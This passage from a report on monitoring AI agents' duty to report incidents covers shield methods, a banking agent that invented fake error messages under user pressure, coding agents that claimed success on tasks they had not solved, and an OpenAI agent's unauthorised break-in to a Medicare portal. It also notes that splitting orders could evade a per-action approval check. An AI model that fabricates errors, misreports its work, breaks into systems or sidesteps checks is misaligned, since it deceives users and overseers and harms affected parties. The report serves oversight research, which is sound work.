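The other test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine has to reach divers without running out of oxygen. In the changed version, oxygen drained twice as fast once it reached a certain level. Shields built for the old rate failed. The adaptive shield succeeded every time, as did a shield that Georgescu and colleagues had built in advance for the new rate.

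The pump also had a liveness goal, that high water is always eventually cleared. The specification check showed that no controller could guarantee this, since methane might never go away. Georgescu and colleagues had to add the assumption that methane-free periods of two steps keep recurring. A duty to report needs a similar assumption, that the messaging service keeps coming back for long enough to send a message. An operator who ran such a check would have to state that assumption before relying on the duty.

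However, this shield only blocks actions that would put the goal out of reach, so liveness stays achievable but is, in the paper's words, "strictly not enforced". In the disk-cleanup session, the shield would stop the agent from closing the ticket at step 8 while a report was still owed, but it would then let the agent list folders forever. STARs does push the agent towards its goal, but both shields have been shown to work only in games and simulated machines, never on a language-model agent that owes someone a report.

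Automatic repair also poses a particular risk to the duty to report. In Seaquest, the program kept the oxygen rule but dropped the goal of reaching some of the divers. If a messaging service failed permanently, the same procedure could weaken "report every incident" to "report every incident while the service works". The new specification would show the change in readable form, but someone would have to read it, and the agent could no longer reach the overseer, who most needs to approve it.

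## What deployed systems show about reporting

Evidence about agents in real use is scarce, and most of it comes from incidents rather than planned studies. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), by three researchers at J.P. Morgan, is the closest thing to a field study of agents that hide their own failures. It starts from an early deployment test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. A user demanded billing data without a one-time password, and the agent refused several times. The user then wrote that the connection would "die" unless the agent gave in. The agent replied with a Python-style error message that included a memory address, and sent two more like it over the next two turns, one of them when asked whether the error was real. The system had produced none of these errors, and when the user offered the password, the agent carried on as normal.

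### Invented errors under pressure

That test is the only case from outside the laboratory, although the paper's subtitle refers to "deployed" agents. The rest of the evidence comes from controlled sessions with the same model. In these sessions, a second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer, and a finite-state machine blocked the customer's requests, such as to see the bill. The team then removed the agent's honest options one level at a time. At level 5, for example, the agent had no billing data and could not drop its role as a bank employee. At level 7, it also could not retract earlier claims. A detector built from text patterns and language-model classifiers flagged replies that blamed an invented failure.

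| Pressure | Turns | Turns flagged as fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 0–3 | 360 | 0 |
| Level 4 | 60 | 0 |
| Level 5, four long sessions | 240 | 14 |
| Level 7, four long sessions | 240 | 71 |

Six of the eight long sessions contained at least one fabrication. One session had a single flagged turn and another had 30. In a level 5 session, the agent blamed a delay on a slow "hand-off" between the customer records and a billing module, though its instructions mentioned only a loading screen. The team also tried correcting the agent by giving it the true billing figures partway through. The agent used the figures when it had not yet invented anything, used them in part after one invention, and ignored them in the other four trials. Each trial ran only once.

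The pressure levels are cumulative, so by level 5 the agent's instructions already permitted plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of answer. The paper calls the inventions "spontaneous", which overstates how unprompted they were. Rodríguez and colleagues also give no accuracy figures for their detector, so we don't know how many inventions it missed. It may miss the more convincing ones, since the agent dropped the obvious fake errors when the simulated customer challenged it with evidence, and settled on one consistent but unfounded cover story.

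The finite-state machine worked as designed and rejected 124 moves in the four level 7 sessions, but it could not check whether what the agent told the customer was true.

### A false report closes the obligation

A monitor that uses classical temporal logic can check any proposition that a labeller supplies, so G(claims_error → error_logged) would have flagged the banking agent's first fake error. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that such fabrications are consistent with anything a monitor can express in that logic. They suggest a similar check, in which a second model compares the agent's claims with the system's records, but they have not tested it.

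They are right about the plain reporting formula, though. A lie does more damage to this monitor than silence does. Suppose that at step 8 of the disk-cleanup session, instead of closing the ticket, the agent falsely tells the overseer that a storage fault destroyed the audit logs. The labeller marks the message as a report because it mentions the loss. The monitor returns to "nothing owed", and the overseer looks for a broken disk. If the agent had stayed silent, the obligation would have remained open and someone could have asked about it.

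A fake crash is closer to silence, because the agent reports nothing and the obligation stays open. But an operator who thinks the crash is real may restart the agent, and the monitor may lose its record of the obligation in the restart.

Coding agents have a milder version of the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run but, according to an outside check, solved only 44% of the tasks. A monitor for "the agent eventually submits its work" would have passed all of that model's runs. Jarmak proposes that a worker's own claim should mark a result as ready for checking, and that the work should count as complete only on independent evidence. The same rule would suit incident reports. The agent's message would mark the obligation "to be checked", and the obligation would close once the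 folder and cause given in the message matched the log.

The banking experiments also suggest a simpler precaution, which is to give the agent a reporting tool that no other rule can block, so that it has an honest option. The agent fabricated nothing in the 360 turns in which it still had one. At level 5, agents in four of five bank divisions fabricated. The exception was the compliance officer, whose formal role let it answer that it was "not authorised to comment". An operator who tells an agent to report incidents but forbids it to mention internal faults may be removing its honest options in the same way.

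### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this happened during internal training and evaluation, so the agent was not yet a deployed product, but the portal was live. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one government body, it found a way to run commands on the portal's server. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

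The published delay is 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September, but documents tabled in the Australian parliament allow a more precise count. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the break-in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June and OpenAI's email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, both in Australian time, which makes the delay a little under 83 days. The 84-day figure seems to combine an American date for the break-in with an Australian date for the email.

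| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in, 19 June | OpenAI's security team has documented it, 12 August | 54 days |
| 12 August | Email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, 10 September | 29 days |
| Email arrives | Agency's security staff read it, 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| Email arrives | Prime Minister's office learns of it | 9 days |

Let "incident" stand for the break-in and "report" for a notice to the Australian government. G(incident → F report) was currently violated for almost 83 days and then currently satisfied. Because the formula sets no deadline, the verdict would have been the same however long the report took. With a limit of 30 days from the break-in, a monitor would have declared a permanent violation on 19 July, 53 days before the email, but only if its labeller had recognised the break-in when it happened. OpenAI did not find the break-in until August,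 and the government's own systems missed it too. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the official investigation would also examine why those systems missed it.

The formula also does not specify who must receive the report. OpenAI emailed an address that was meant for security tips from the public and that staff checked once a day. Depending on what "report" means, the obligation ended when the email arrived, when someone read it a day and a half later, or when it reached people who could respond on behalf of the government. A monitor that waits for a receipt would have kept the obligation open at least until 11 September.

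### The agent's duty and the company's

An agent that causes an incident owes a report to the company that runs it. The company may then owe one to the people affected or to a regulator. In the Medicare case these duties would be:

- for the agent, G(incident → F agent_report);
- for the company, G(aware → F notice), where "aware" holds when the company learns of an incident.

None of the published accounts mentions a report by the agent, or an instruction to make one. OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A monitor on the agent might have shortened the 54 days before that discovery, but it could not have shortened the next 29, when people at OpenAI knew and had not yet told Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation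 and send a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

If a reporting deadline runs from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that checks its logs less often has less to report. A company that reviews its logs once a year can learn of an incident 364 days after it happens and still notify everyone on time. The reporting duty therefore also needs a way to limit the time to discovery, such as an agent that reports its own incidents or a requirement to check the logs at fixed intervals.

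When an OpenAI agent breached a government website, Australia did not require AI companies to report such incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies decide for themselves whether to disclose them, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report rogue behaviour "immediately". But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations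 on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the recommendations set no reporting rule and no start date. Nobody could build a monitor for this requirement yet, because it has no fixed time limit.

### What developers say they monitor

OpenAI has changed its monitoring since the summer. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), Kwon credited this alarm with much faster notice in another case, in which OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about unauthorised access within 48 hours. This compares with 83 days if the 48 hours ran from the access itself, or 29 days if they ran from when OpenAI noticed it.

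At the same hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said that after OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases on Australian sites. As described earlier, Anthropic also screens the actions of its 30,000 internal agents before they happen and reviews transcripts afterwards.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose authors include employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, recommends automated monitors that track an agent's behaviour in real time and either stop it or call in a person. It recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high or an action is hard to undo, and lists deleting data as an irreversible action. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly calibrated monitors may overwhelm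 the people who receive the alerts.

These descriptions are all of checks for bad events. An alarm for unexpected internet use enforces a safety requirement, something like G ¬unexpected_access, and a search through old transcripts looks for the same kind of event after the fact. None of the descriptions mentions a temporal formula, an automaton or a list of open obligations. No news report or developer's document up to December 2026 appears to describe a formal liveness monitor on a working agent, though one may exist, since companies don't publish everything they run.

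An alarm for unexpected access already supplies the label "incident", the harder of the two labels to get. The company would only have to record that the alarm created an obligation to tell the affected party, and keep that obligation open until someone had done so.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets time limits, though they do not apply yet. The three relevant articles all concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure.

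Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

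| Kind of incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

These are outer limits, and the provider generally has to report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

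In metric temporal logic, the general rule is G(aware → F[0,15 days] notice). Because the rule sets a deadline, every violation becomes certain on a known day. The requirement to report "immediately" is much harder to check, because someone would have to record when the company became reasonably sure of the cause.

A monitor for this rule has to read the company's own records rather than run inside an agent's session, because 15 days may cover thousands of sessions. In those records, "aware" is the entry that opens an incident file and "notice" is the message to the authority. A ticket system with due dates would be enough. Labels are again the weak point, because the monitor can't start counting the 15 days until someone at the company records that it is aware of the incident.

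OpenAI's 29 days would have exceeded all three limits. The comparison is only an illustration, since the Act did not cover the case and a leak of aggregate statistics might not count as a serious incident. Article 73 also lets a company send an incomplete first report and complete it later, so an unfinished investigation, the reason OpenAI gave for waiting, does not extend the deadline.

The three articles require companies, not the agent itself, to report. A company could meet these duties with an agent that never mentions its own mistakes, as long as people or other software find the incidents.

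### An approval step that denies by default

Article 14 sets no time limit for an overseer's decision and no amount of money above which one is needed, so an engineer who wants to turn it into a runtime check for purchases has to supply both. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, works through an example. SARC is a framework for writing down an agent's state, actions, rewards and constraints, and for turning the constraints into checks at fixed points in the agent's loop. The example is an agent that places purchase orders for a company:

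1. Besanson interprets "effective oversight" to mean that a person must approve every order of €50,000 or more.
2. Before the agent's next action runs, a check looks at the tool and the amount. If the action is an order above the threshold, the system holds it.
3. A router sends the order to a group of purchasing managers, who have 600 seconds to approve, deny or change it. A changed order goes through the same check again.
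4. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the system denies the order.

The system logs each step, including which constraint applied and what the answer was. Besanson also proposes using this log to supply the data that Article 72 requires.

Without the 600-second limit, the rule would be G(held → F ruling), and no monitor could ever detect a violation, just as with "report after every incident". With the limit, the rule is G(held → F[0,600] ruling), and a monitor can tell after ten minutes that a ruling is missing. The default goes further than a monitor would, because the system supplies the missing ruling itself. As long as its clock works, every held order gets a ruling in time, whatever the managers do. The remaining requirement for the managers is a pure safety requirement, that no large order goes through without approval.

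Denial by default has a price when managers are busy. Besanson models the wait as a queue with random arrivals and random handling times. Suppose ten orders arrive per hour and a manager needs five minutes for each on average. With one manager, the average wait before anyone looks at an order is

(10/12) / (12 − 10) = 0.417 hours, or 25 minutes.

With one manager, about 60% of orders would wait longer than 600 seconds. With two, the average wait falls to about one minute, and only about 2% of orders wait longer than 600 seconds. The model assumes that no order leaves the queue early, so it overstates the wait once the system starts denying orders. It still shows that the number of managers largely determines whether the oversight works. With one manager, the system would deny many orders that nobody had considered.

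The check also looks at one action at a time, so an agent could avoid it by placing two orders of €30,000. And the first step is a legal interpretation that a court might reject. Besanson says that SARC does not certify compliance with the law. SARC's tests are simulations of a purchasing task, repeated with 50 random seeds. In the tests, SARC let no forbidden action through as long as its checks were exact, as one would expect of a gate that all actions must pass.

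The method only partly carries over to reports. Denial is a safe default for an order that has not gone out, but in the disk-cleanup session the audit logs have already been deleted by the time a report is due. After 600 seconds without a report, the platform would have to default to something it can still do, such as blocking further deletions and alerting the overseer itself. To use denial, the operator has to check earlier, holding the deletion at step 7 until a person approves it. For an agent that deletes thousands of temporary files a day, that requires either many approvers or a good rule for which deletions matter.
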